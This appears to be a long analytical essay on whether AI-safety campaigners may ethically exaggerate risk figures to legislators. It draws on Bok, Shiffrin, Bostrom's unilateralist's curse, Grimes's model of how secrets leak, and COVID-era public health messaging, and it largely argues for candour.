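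De Lazari-Radek and Singer seem right about what follows from judging every act by its consequences. Hooker's reply gives a reason to doubt that starting point, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure of it. A campaigner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even defenders of secret deception require near-perfect secrecy. She can't keep that secrecy while campaigning for a law, since she has to repeat the false figure on the public record and work with colleagues who know the real one.

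Singer's work on charity shows how quickly suspicion follows. In a passage reproduced by Pomona College, Singer writes that we should advocate a less demanding morality if advocating a very demanding one leads to worse results, and cites Sidgwick's distinction in support. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer had come to recommend giving roughly 10 percent of income and suspected Singer of concealing what utilitarianism demands. After a podcaster interviewed Singer about esoteric morality, Caplan declared the suspicion confirmed in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Recommending a target that people will meet is not a lie, but anyone who has read Singer's defence of secrecy can no longer tell from the recommendation alone how much Singer thinks people ought to give.

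### Putting the exaggeration to the public

Sissela Bok proposed a test for lies in her book *Lying* (1978). As she restated it in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (2006), someone considering a lie for a good purpose should first look for a way to achieve that purpose without deception. They should then set out the moral reasons for the lie and the arguments against it. Finally, they should ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons.

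The last step corrects a bias in the liar's judgment. According to Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok thinks people planning a lie easily find good reasons for it, while people who have been lied to almost never see any. The would-be liar should therefore consult her conscience, then friends and colleagues, and then "persons of all allegiances". Often she can't consult anyone without giving the lie away, so she has to imagine their answers.

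Bok wants the public to judge the policy of lying rather than the individual lie. Some policies pass this test, even though no lie works on someone who knows about it. She sees no difficulty in openly defending lies to persecutors who are hunting their victims. The public would approve, and a persecutor who had read about the policy still wouldn't know whether a particular householder was lying.

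Now suppose that the twelve members of a campaign group privately put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 percent. They agree to tell legislators and reporters that it is 50 percent until a bill requiring safety tests becomes law. (Both figures are only illustrations.)

The group probably fails at Bok's first step, because it has honest alternatives. It could publish the 10 percent figure and argue that this is more than enough to justify the bill, since nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. If legislators still voted the bill down, the group could ask them whether they doubted the number or thought the tests wouldn't help, and then answer that objection.

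A group lobbying for an AI bill may defend deception with reasons much like Lyndon Johnson's. During the 1964 presidential election, Johnson campaigned as the candidate of peace while his administration planned to escalate the war in Vietnam, and the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign began early the next year. A 1978 review of *Lying* in The New York Review of Books quotes Bok's summary of the administration's case: candour would have lost votes, opponents might have distorted the explanation, there was too little time to educate the public, and the plans weren't final. The lobbying group could sincerely give nearly all of these reasons. Bok admits that such arguments can look persuasive, which is partly why she doesn't leave the judgement to the people making them.

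The reasonable public here includes the legislators, their voters, and people the bill would burden, such as the owner of a small company that can't afford the tests, or a patient waiting for a drug that an untested system might have found sooner. It also includes other researchers, whose honest estimate of 10 percent will now sound complacent. Many supporters of the bill might approve of the exaggeration, so asking only them would prove little. The group could also imagine a company that privately puts the risk at 10 percent but tells legislators 1 percent, because it believes its medical research will save millions of lives. If the members would condemn the company, they need to explain why their own deception is acceptable. Being right about the bill is not enough, since the company thinks it is right too.

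The group might answer that the public will thank them afterwards, and Fullinwider does allow a lie to be justified after the event. But if the law passes and no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the law prevented one, so the group could not show that the public had anything to thank them for.

Bok also objects that "deceiving the people for the sake of the people" is self-contradictory in a democracy, unless the people have genuinely consented to the deceit. A legislator might accept heavy costs to avert a 50 percent chance of extinction but refuse the same costs at 10 percent. If she votes for the bill because of the false figure, she hasn't consented to the actual trade-off, and the voters she represents have lost their say in it. Voters do allow for exaggeration by politicians, but mostly in slogans and promises. The group is presenting its number as an expert estimate so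 that people won't discount it in the same way.

If the policy becomes public, the group will lose the power to reassure people as well as to alarm them. The New York Review of Books makes this point about doctors. Patients who know that doctors lie about diagnoses will not believe a doctor who says a tumour is benign, even when it is. Likewise, if the group checks a rumour that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory and truthfully reports that it is false, legislators who know the group deceived them about the 50 percent figure will wonder whether it is manipulating them again.

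### How people learn one another's minds

For Bok, much of the harm in lying comes from the loss of trust when people discover or suspect it. Seana Shiffrin, in *Speech Matters* (2014), argues that there is something wrong even with a lie that nobody discovers. People need to know one another's thoughts to cooperate, treat each other properly and correct their own mistakes, but they can't observe those thoughts, and behaviour alone is a poor guide to them. Only sincere speech can convey them precisely, because a speaker can vouch for a statement as what she believes. A liar gives the same assurance for something she doesn't believe. If lying were permissible whenever it served a good end, a speaker's assurance would no longer give anyone a reason to believe her.

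Suppose a legislator knows that half the groups that visit her think the risk is 10 percent and half think it is 50 percent. If they all speak honestly, she can tell which is which. If the groups that believe 10 percent also say 50, her best guess about what any one group believes is the average, 30 percent. The groups that really believe 50 percent lose the most, because they can no longer show her that they believe it.

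One undetected lie would not ruin testimony, so a critic could say that Shiffrin's argument is as weak as Kant's claim that the householder's lie undermines contracts. Shiffrin can answer that the liar is acting on a permission that would ruin testimony if everyone had it. How persuasive this is probably depends on how much the reader already cares about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But the argument has unusual force for AI risk, because people can learn a campaigner's estimate of the chance of extinction only by asking her.

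Shiffrin treats misleading as a separate wrong from lying. The difference might matter to the legislator because asking a direct question can help her if a speaker is misleading her with carefully chosen truths, but not if the speaker is willing to lie.

### When openness misleads

The hardest challenge to this defence of sincerity comes from the philosophy of science. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Moore sets out John's reasoning, then criticises it, in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018). A lay person who believes a scientific claim assumes that claims which meet scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for this claim to have reached her because it met those standards. People who reject climate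 science usually accept the first assumption but doubt the second, and they judge how well the institutions work by a folk picture of science that is far from the reality.

John's main example is the "climategate" affair of 2009, when a large number of climate scientists' emails became public just before an international summit. One scientist had written of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline", and in another email had promised to keep two papers out of a United Nations climate report. This looked like fraud to outsiders, but Moore reports that closer inspection showed no fraud and little out of the ordinary. In a line quoted in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (2018), John compares such openness to publicising the inner workings of sausage factories, which doesn't necessarily sell sausages. Seeing more of how the scientists worked had led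 some people to reject well-founded claims.

John therefore recommends what he calls "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. The scientist tries to bring lay people to the best-founded beliefs, even if she has to mask uncertainties or claim more precision than she has. Moore thinks experts routinely do this, and cites the economist Dani Rodrik, who says economists disagree freely about trade agreements in seminars but keep their doubts out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

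Estimates of AI risk are very easy to misunderstand in this way. If a legislator asks the researcher how she arrived at 10 percent, she may truthfully say that she weighed some arguments, considered what her colleagues thought and settled on a number that seemed about right. People often have to forecast like this when there are no past cases to count. But a legislator who thinks scientific numbers come from instruments may decide that she made it up and that there is no danger, which leaves him further from her view than he was before she explained it.

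John's argument gives her a reason to consider how her audience will interpret her candour. It may also excuse some insincerity in people who speak for a group. If she reports an expert panel's estimate of 5 percent without mentioning her own estimate of 10 percent, she has told her audience what the panel thinks, which may be all they wanted to know.

It does not excuse the group that says 50 percent. Well-leading is supposed to give people beliefs that meet scientific standards, and the 50 percent figure doesn't meet even the group's own standards. John also proposes replacing the duties he rejects with a rule against "wishful speaking" by scientists, which roughly means letting the effect one wants decide what one presents as the facts. The group chose 50 percent in just that way.

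Moore mainly objects that scientists could not openly admit to well-leading without defeating it, so it fails a publicity test much as an outright lie would. Well-leading also depends on an audience that already trusts the experts. The people reading the climate emails did not trust them, and signs that the scientists had tried to evade disclosure made matters worse. Moore finds the attitude behind well-leading uncomfortably familiar, and recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 percent of American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer.

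He also argues that lay people seldom have to judge science alone. They rely on representatives, journalists and campaigners who have looked more closely. A parliamentary committee investigated the climate emails, and the AIDS activists of ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, also defends sincerity, transparency and honesty against John, using journalists as her example. The researcher could use the same help. She can give her number, explain how people arrive at such numbers, and name someone independent who has examined her reasoning. Some legislators will still misunderstand her. But as Moore points out, John himself convincingly explains why the climate emails looked worse than they were, so telling people more can correct this kind of misunderstanding.

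### Deceptions agreed to in advance

Some deceptions pass Bok's test because the people they affect have already accepted them. A company can tell its staff that it will sometimes send them simulated phishing emails to see who clicks the link. An employee who falls for one has been fooled, but under a policy she knew about and could have objected to. The policy still works after it is announced because employees don't know which emails are fake. An AI company could test its guards or its incident hotline in the same way.

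Bok also accepts some deception in war, most clearly in self-defence. Armies expect ruses from one another. The laws of war permit camouflage, decoys and false troop movements, but they forbid pretending to surrender in order to attack. Shiffrin's argument helps explain the difference, because enemies who can't believe each other's offers to surrender have no way to stop fighting.

A ruse can deceive people who never agreed to it. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and President Eisenhower authorised a spokesman to insist that it had been on a weather mission. The Soviets had captured the pilot, so the story was much more likely to fool Americans than the Soviets. When Khrushchev exposed it, a summit in Paris collapsed, and Eisenhower later called the lie his greatest regret in office. A staged AI emergency could go wrong in a similar way. Even if the officials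 taking part had agreed to surprise drills, a legislator who had not could hear about the emergency on the news and vote for new powers because of it.

If voters agreed in advance to let experts exaggerate, on the grounds that people react too weakly to remote dangers, legislators would learn to adjust the experts' numbers back down. Most people who set a clock five minutes fast to get themselves out of the house soon learn to subtract the five minutes. Engineers use a better method. They design a bridge for several times the load they expect and say so openly. A legislature could likewise ask experts for their honest estimate of AI risk, require developers to prepare for a risk several times higher, and write the multiple into the law.

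## Estimating what a deception would gain and cost

The campaign group that tells legislators the risk is 50 percent while believing it is 10 would fail Bok's test, but a member who judges actions only by their results may not mind. She wants to know whether the exaggeration makes the safety bill more likely to pass, so she has to weigh what the group gains if nobody discovers the lie against what it loses if somebody does.

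Suppose the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing if the group reports its real number. Lying raises that chance to 40 percent if the lie isn't exposed before the vote, and cuts it to 10 percent if it is. (The numbers in these calculations are illustrations unless they come from a named study.) The gain, G, is 10 percentage points, and the loss, L, is 20. If the probability of exposure is q, the expected gain is (1 − q) × G and the expected loss is q × L. The two are equal when q = G/(G + L), which here is 10/30, or 33 percent. A lie with a 20 percent chance of exposure raises the bill's overall chance of passing to 34 percent, while one with a 50 percent chance of exposure lowers it to 25 percent.

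The break-even stays at 33 percent however many lives the bill would save, because G and L both grow in proportion to that number. Someone who says that eight billion lives justify a lie has given a reason to care about the bill's chances, but still has to show that lying improves them.

G is only what the lie gains over the group's best honest option. If the group could honestly raise the bill's chance of passing to 37 percent, the lie adds 3 points and risks losing 27, so the break-even is 10 percent.

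L is easy to underestimate, because exposure would damage more than this bill. The group may later want to propose amendments, support a treaty or warn about a particular system. If losing the legislators' trust would harm that work as much as losing another 70 points on this bill, L is 90 and the break-even is again 10 percent. The group would have to guess most of these numbers, although public health researchers have measured some losses of trust.

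### Trust that several groups share

Legislators who hear from a dozen AI groups in a month won't remember exactly which one said what. If one group turns out to have lied, the others lose credibility too. They all rely on the same epistemic commons, a shared stock of trust and reliable information that any speaker can damage.

Suppose ten groups each consider exaggerating, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposure. A group that looks only at its own risk sees that 5 percent is far below the break-even point of 33 percent, and that its lie would raise the bill's chance to 38.5 percent. But if all ten lie independently, the chance that none is exposed is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one is. If a single exposure cuts the bill's chance to 10 percent, and ten lies persuade legislators no better than one, the bill's overall chance is about 28 percent,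 lower than the 30 percent it would have if every group told the truth. With seven liars, the bill's chance is still slightly above 30 percent. An eighth lie, no different from the others, brings it below.

The group that lies also keeps all the donations it raises with its alarming number, while honest groups bear much of the damage if the lie is exposed. If Leahy and Gabe are right that each lie makes lying more acceptable to people nearby, the number of liars will tend to grow. The groups could have fewer separate secrets to keep if they agreed on one false figure, but then a single leaked email could discredit all of them.

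### What known exaggerators do to true warnings

Exaggeration can do damage even if nobody proves that a particular speaker lied. Legislators only need to know that some speakers would raise the alarm whatever the facts.

Suppose legislators hear about 1,000 new AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and one speaker reports on each. Honest speakers give warnings for 90 percent of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, for 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a legislator who hears a warning should raise her estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous from 10 percent to 50 percent. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

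Now suppose that half of the speakers would warn about any system. The dangerous systems attract 95 warnings. The safe ones attract 495, of which 45 are honest mistakes and 450 come from speakers who would warn regardless. Only 95 of the 590 warnings are correct, so a warning should now raise the legislator's estimate to just 16 percent.

Dishonest warnings make it harder for honest speakers to convince others of a real danger. If everyone is honest, two independent warnings about the same system should raise a legislator's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10 percent to 90 percent. If half of all speakers would warn whether or not the system was dangerous, two warnings raise her estimate only to 25 percent. She would then need four warnings to reach 50 percent, compared with one when everyone is honest.

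If the legislators don't know about the exaggerators, they will go on treating each warning as 50 percent likely to be right, and the exaggerators will get their way until the legislators notice that they have acted on hundreds of false alarms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar danger in *Import AI 405* (2025). People who expect powerful AI soon may dramatise a specific misuse to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse never happens, they look alarmist, and their audience takes later risks less seriously. Clark adds that talking about a misuse might inspire somebody to try it. Sincere warnings carry both risks too, but a speaker who inflates the probability will raise false alarms more often.

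### When the deceiver is wrong

The group could also be wrong about the bill. Suppose its members think the bill has a 75 percent chance of helping and a 25 percent chance of doing equal harm. A 10-point increase in the bill's chance of passing is then worth only 5 points, because the lie may be helping to pass a harmful law. For the same reason, the 20-point drop that exposure would cause counts as only 10. The 70 points of lost trust stay the same, because the group will need that trust whether or not this bill is any good. G is now 5 and L is 80, so the break-even falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

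Advocates get few chances to discover such mistakes. *difficulties of eschatological policy making linkpost*, a forum post that summarises another essay by Clark, stresses that people working on AI policy get little feedback on what they do, and that this feedback may be corrupted. A lie corrupts it further. If the group had said 10 percent, a sceptical legislator might have explained why she thought the bill was wrong for a risk of that size. Because she has only heard 50 percent, she never raises that objection.

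Even if each group is usually right about when a lie is worth telling, a movement of many groups will often get it wrong. Suppose a certain lie would do more harm than good, and each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone.

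In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every agent wants what is best for all and estimates an action's value with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent with the highest estimate decides. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to get further above it. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overrated the prize. If the harm from an action equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors, each agent has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the action beneficial, and with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas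 of farmland.

The same problem arises in reverse for a reputation for honesty, which any one of the ten groups can spoil even if the other nine stay honest. Bostrom and colleagues treat such spoiling as formally equivalent to the original unilateralist's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Each agent can demand a larger margin before acting, since she may be the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation of the error in the agents' estimates when there are two agents, and a full one when there are four. Agents can also pool their information, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. For a lie, the imagined vote is the most practical of these, since any ally the group consults could reveal the lie. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should include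 everyone the action would affect. If so, the group would have to imagine legislators and the public voting to be deceived, which brings it back to Bok's test.

The ten groups in the example decide independently, but real advocacy groups read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Their errors will therefore overlap, and the true figure would probably be lower than 65 percent. Shared donors and enthusiasm could also lead them all to make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not correct it.

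*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who defied everyone around them have often done great good, and that pressure to conform is already strong. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably thought he shouldn't. A commenter on the post replies that many of those peers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were not really judging by the common good.

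The cases of Semmelweis, Ellsberg and Schindler are a good reason not to stay silent just because one's colleagues do. They give little support to lying to the public, since Semmelweis and Ellsberg told people unwelcome truths, and Schindler deceived the Nazis. A researcher who breaks with her colleagues to say that she thinks the risk is 10 percent has much more in common with Ellsberg than a group that also believes it is 10 percent but says 50.

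### How long secrets last

The break-even is useful only to someone who can estimate the chance of exposure. Grimes (2016) developed the best-known model of how secrets leak, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light. The model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people know, the chance of a leak in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that the secret is out after t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718.

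To estimate p, Grimes worked backwards from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, continued for 25 years after penicillin became an effective treatment, and Grimes put the number who knew at 6,700. For the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, he used 500 people and six years. The lowest estimate of p, from PRISM, was about 1 in 244,000 per person per year. At that rate, a group that wants less than a 5 percent chance of exposure can have at most 2,531 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century.

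For a campaign group with twelve members, the PRISM rate implies about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a leak over five years. The FBI rate, some 60 times higher, implies about 1 in 70. Both are far below every break-even probability calculated above, so the group would find these results reassuring.

But Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favoured the conspirators. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be a hundred times larger. Underestimating p is a sensible precaution when arguing that huge hoaxes fail, but it would be reckless to rely on the same low estimate when planning a small lie. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than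 on investors, auditors or the main securities regulator. The group's members have probably given their real estimates before, such as in an old interview or a survey of researchers, and a reporter could find them without inside help.

Other criticisms suggest that secrets are safer than Grimes thought. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also denies that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Snowden, a telephone company technician and two agency employees had revealed parts of the surveillance, but little happened because they could not prove as much as Snowden later did. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments from leaks don't rule out small conspiracies that never need to recruit anyone, and a twelve-person campaign group could easily be one.

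The mathematics also had problems. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and found that the chance of exposure eventually fell. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, explained that this was impossible, since an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. Another reader in the same discussion objected that three such different cases couldn't give a general value of p. That objection still stands, and it makes the model a poor guide to any particular lie.

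Better evidence comes from business. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients faced much closer scrutiny. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) used the additional frauds this exposed to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times. Lies don't always get found out, then, and advocates of honesty shouldn't rest their case on the claim that they do. A detection rate of a third matches the break-even rate for the single bill, and is well above the 10 percent that applies once later trust counts. The comparison is loose, though, because a company leaves false accounts that an auditor can check, while the group's lie is about what its members believe.

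Secrets may also be getting harder to keep. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. It cites a series of data breaches, including the 2015 theft of personnel records covering 22 million US government employees and family members.

### When time seems to be running out

Hagen reports the philosopher David Coady's argument that exposing a conspiracy doesn't always defeat it, because many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. The campaign group's lie has to go undetected only until the vote. If people discover the lie a year later, the law may well stay in force, and the group will have lost only its future credibility.

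The most serious argument for lying about AI concerns a campaigner who believes that uncontrollable AI will arrive within two years and that this bill is the last real chance to prevent it. She expects people to be alive to resent the lie only if the bill passes, and her reputation in ten years' time matters very little compared with their survival. The 70 points of lost trust therefore drop out of L, and the break-even probability of exposure before the vote rises from 10 percent to 33 percent. If the lie is certain to go undetected until after the vote, L is zero, and lying has the higher expected value however likely later exposure is.

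The argument is valid if there is only one decision left, but a two-year emergency would contain many. Officials would have to write the rules, appoint inspectors, persuade other countries to join and decide what to do when a company reported something alarming. Each time, they would need to believe the people warning them, sometimes within hours. Suppose five such decisions all have to go well, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so if officials trust their advisers and a 60 percent chance if they don't. The chance that all five go well is 33 percent with trust and 8 percent without it. A short emergency may therefore depend on trust more than ordinary politics does, because in ordinary politics there is usually time to check what people say.

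The campaigner could also be wrong about the two years, as confident forecasters of AI have been before. If she gives her short timeline a 50 percent chance, and accepts that all 70 points of lost trust matter if it is wrong, she should count 35 of them. The break-even for exposure before the vote is then about 15 percent, much closer to the patient campaigner's 10 than to 33. For exposure after the vote, it is 22 percent, whereas certainty about the deadline would have justified any risk. If the bill matters far more when time is short, lost trust counts for less, but sinking the bill also does more harm, so the break-even for exposure before the vote can never exceed 33 percent.

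Some people who expect very little time draw the opposite lesson about how to speak. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, says there probably isn't time to start with more familiar issues and work up to the real one over many years, so advocates should talk about the real danger now. Someone could accept this argument against understatement and still exaggerate. But it shows that urgency gives the group a reason to try the blunt truth before a lie, because a legislator who has only heard about fraud and job losses hasn't yet rejected the honest case.

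If the campaigner's deadline passes and the danger remains, she will probably set a new deadline and have the same reason to lie again, even if she had planned to lie only once. A group that decided in 2024 that it had two years left, and sacrificed its credibility on that basis, would need that credibility today.

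## What public health messaging shows about shading the truth

The break-even calculations depend on how much a deception gains and how much is lost if it is discovered, and most of the figures used so far were made up. The COVID-19 pandemic provides real evidence. Health officials had to advise whole countries about a danger they barely understood, and some chose their words partly for the effect they would have. During those years, researchers also ran experiments on whether candour makes people trust a speaker less.

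### The advice against masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. In the tweet, reproduced in Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks*, he wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching coronavirus" and that everyone would be at risk if healthcare providers couldn't get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that there was no reason to walk around with a mask, though masks were important for infected people. This matched the advice of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, which wanted to keep scarce masks for health workers and people with symptoms.

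In April the CDC reversed itself and recommended face coverings for nearly everyone outside the home. The agency cited studies of how people without symptoms spread the virus, according to PolitiFact's *Video shows outdated face mask guidance*. Fauci gave another reason in June, when the financial news site TheStreet asked him about the early advice. He said the public health community had been worried because N95 and surgical masks were "in very short supply". In the transcript in *Dr Fauci says health officials downplayed the need*, from the partisan blog Daily Kos, he also says that "masks work" and give the wearer some protection.

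Fauci said the shortage was a reason for the advice, but he did not say that officials had privately thought healthy people would benefit from masks. Mediaite's headline overstates this as an admission that officials had misled people. According to Romper's *Dr. Fauci Says His Initial Stance On Face Masks*, he later told ABC News that about 40 to 45 percent of infections turned out to be in people with no symptoms, so nobody could tell who was infectious.

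That defence explains most of the reversal as a response to new evidence. If masks mainly stop infected people from spreading the virus, and infected people know they are ill, healthy people have little reason to wear them. Once it is clear that many infected people feel fine, everyone has a reason to wear them.

But Adams had also claimed that masks would not protect the public from catching the virus, and the discovery of silent spread doesn't affect that claim. Officials wanted masks for nurses partly because masks protect nurses. They could have argued that nurses benefit more because they have training, fitted masks and hours of close contact with patients, but that only supports telling the public that masks would probably do them little good. Unless Adams was sincerely certain, his unqualified "NOT effective" shaded the truth. To call it a lie, a critic would need evidence that Adams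 believed masks did protect the public, and neither the tweet nor Fauci's later remarks provide any.

Officials did not hide the shortage, since the tweet mentions it. A writer for Gizmodo Australia argued that Fauci could have told people in February that masks worked but that doctors and nurses needed them first. People might then have rushed to buy masks, but the writer answers that the government was seizing most of them in transit anyway, so few were reaching the shops. If that is right, the overstatement saved few masks for hospitals. It may also have discouraged a supermarket cashier from making a mask out of an old shirt, even though that would not have reduced the supply for hospitals.

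### Fauci's rising number

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The threshold depends on R0, the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. The standard formula, which DNA Science sets out in a defence of Fauci, is 1 − 1/R0. An R0 of 3 gives a threshold of about 67 percent, 4 gives 75 percent, and 10 gives 90 percent.

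Early data from China and Italy suggested an R0 of about 3, so most experts, including Fauci, said that 60 to 70 percent of people would need to be immune for herd immunity. Around November 2020, Fauci began saying 70 to 75 percent. At an online Harvard event in December, he spoke of vaccinating 75 to 80 percent (Harvard Gazette, 2020), and on 15 December he said 75 to 85 percent (Governing, *75 to 85% would have to get vaccinated to have herd immunity*, 2020).

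Fauci then explained the increases to Donald McNeil of The New York Times, whose article also ran in Deccan Herald as *How much herd immunity is enough*. He said he had based them partly on new science and partly on a gut feeling that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70 to 75 percent when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. After newer polls showed that 60 percent or more would, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80 and 85. He put the real range at 70 to 90 percent, but would not say 90 himself because it might discourage people.

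There were good scientific reasons to raise the estimate. Chinese scientists had found that they had undercounted the first wave of cases. Events at which one person infected dozens could push the reproduction number up to 4, 5 or 6, and more contagious variants were appearing. The epidemiologists McNeil consulted thought the original range was almost certainly too low. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and David Morens, Fauci's own adviser, agreed that the threshold could be 85 percent or higher. DNA Science concludes that Fauci was only responding to the new variants. But Fauci himself linked the increases to polls about willingness to take a vaccine, which don't measure how contagious a virus is.

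This is a clear case of shading, because Fauci made the problem sound easier than he thought it was. Whether he also lied depends on what he believed in November. Suppose he already thought the threshold lay between 70 and 90 percent, with every value in that range equally likely. He would then have thought it 75 percent likely that the threshold was above the "70 to 75" he was giving the public. Philosophers who count a statement as a lie when the speaker thinks it is probably false would say he lied.

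Fauci defended himself by appealing to humility, since nobody knew the real number. Lipsitch said much the same, calling his own figure a "guesstimate". But other officials admitted the uncertainty. The CDC wrote on its website that experts did not know the threshold, and Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunization, said "We should say we just don't know." Fauci could have given his full range from the start. It was so wide that he could instead pick whichever part suited the polls without naming a figure he thought impossible. A speaker on AI risk has even more room to choose figures this way.

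Marginal Revolution's *Dr. Fauci, Straussian* (2020) called the episode Straussian, after Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who argued that earlier thinkers had hidden their real views from most readers. Fauci himself revealed his concealment in a national newspaper within weeks. In Grimes's model of how secrets leak, a leak is a rare event, but someone who shades the truth for the public's good may not think there is anything to hide.

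No one has shown that the lower figures persuaded anybody to take a vaccine, and they could have misled people who needed the number for planning. A mayor who meant to lift restrictions at 70 percent immunity would have lifted them too early if the true threshold was 85 percent.

### Raising the sense of threat

SPI-B was the behavioural science group that advised SAGE, the UK government's scientific committee. In *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), the group wrote that many people still did not feel personally threatened by Covid-19, perhaps because the death rate in their age group was low. It recommended raising the sense of threat among the complacent through "hard-hitting emotional messaging". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published a copy as *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023), which carries a warning not to share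 it beyond the government and SAGE participants.

Critics took that sentence as proof that the government had set out to frighten its citizens. Gavin Morgan, a psychologist who took part in SPI-B, told the journalist Laura Dodsworth for her book *A State of Fear* (2021) that using fear as a means of control was not ethical.

In the advisers' defence, they said in their next sentence that such messages must also show people how to reduce the danger. They listed the idea as one of ten options, warned that its side effects "could be negative", and admitted that they had worked quickly from evidence that often lacked peer review. They did not suggest saying anything false, either. But they didn't distinguish between people who underestimated their risk and people who already knew it was small. If a man of 25 thought the virus could not hurt him, a frightening but accurate advertisement would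 have corrected his mistake. If he already knew that his own risk was small, making him feel in serious danger would have misled him, even if every word of the advertisement was true.

The advisers also proposed emphasising people's responsibility to protect others, which would have avoided the problem. This responsibility was the best honest reason for a healthy 25-year-old to stay at home. The advisers rated this option the same as the threat messages for effectiveness, cost and practicality, and expected its side effects to be positive.

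Frightening messages tend to work. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This is a modest effect, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one. They found no circumstances in which fear backfired. But a message can be both frightening and accurate, so these results don't show that exaggeration adds anything. They also measure whether people followed the message's recommendation, which is a benefit only if the recommendation was right.

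### What candour costs

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of candour in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Their preregistered experiments, which followed an analysis plan set in advance, included more than 13,000 people, about half Danish and half American. Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read clear information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

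In survey experiments, people who read clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University argues in *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who hesitate because of openness have reasons officials can still address, and that openness protects trust in the long term. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes beyond the experiments, because survey answers can't show how much people will trust an official in the next crisis.

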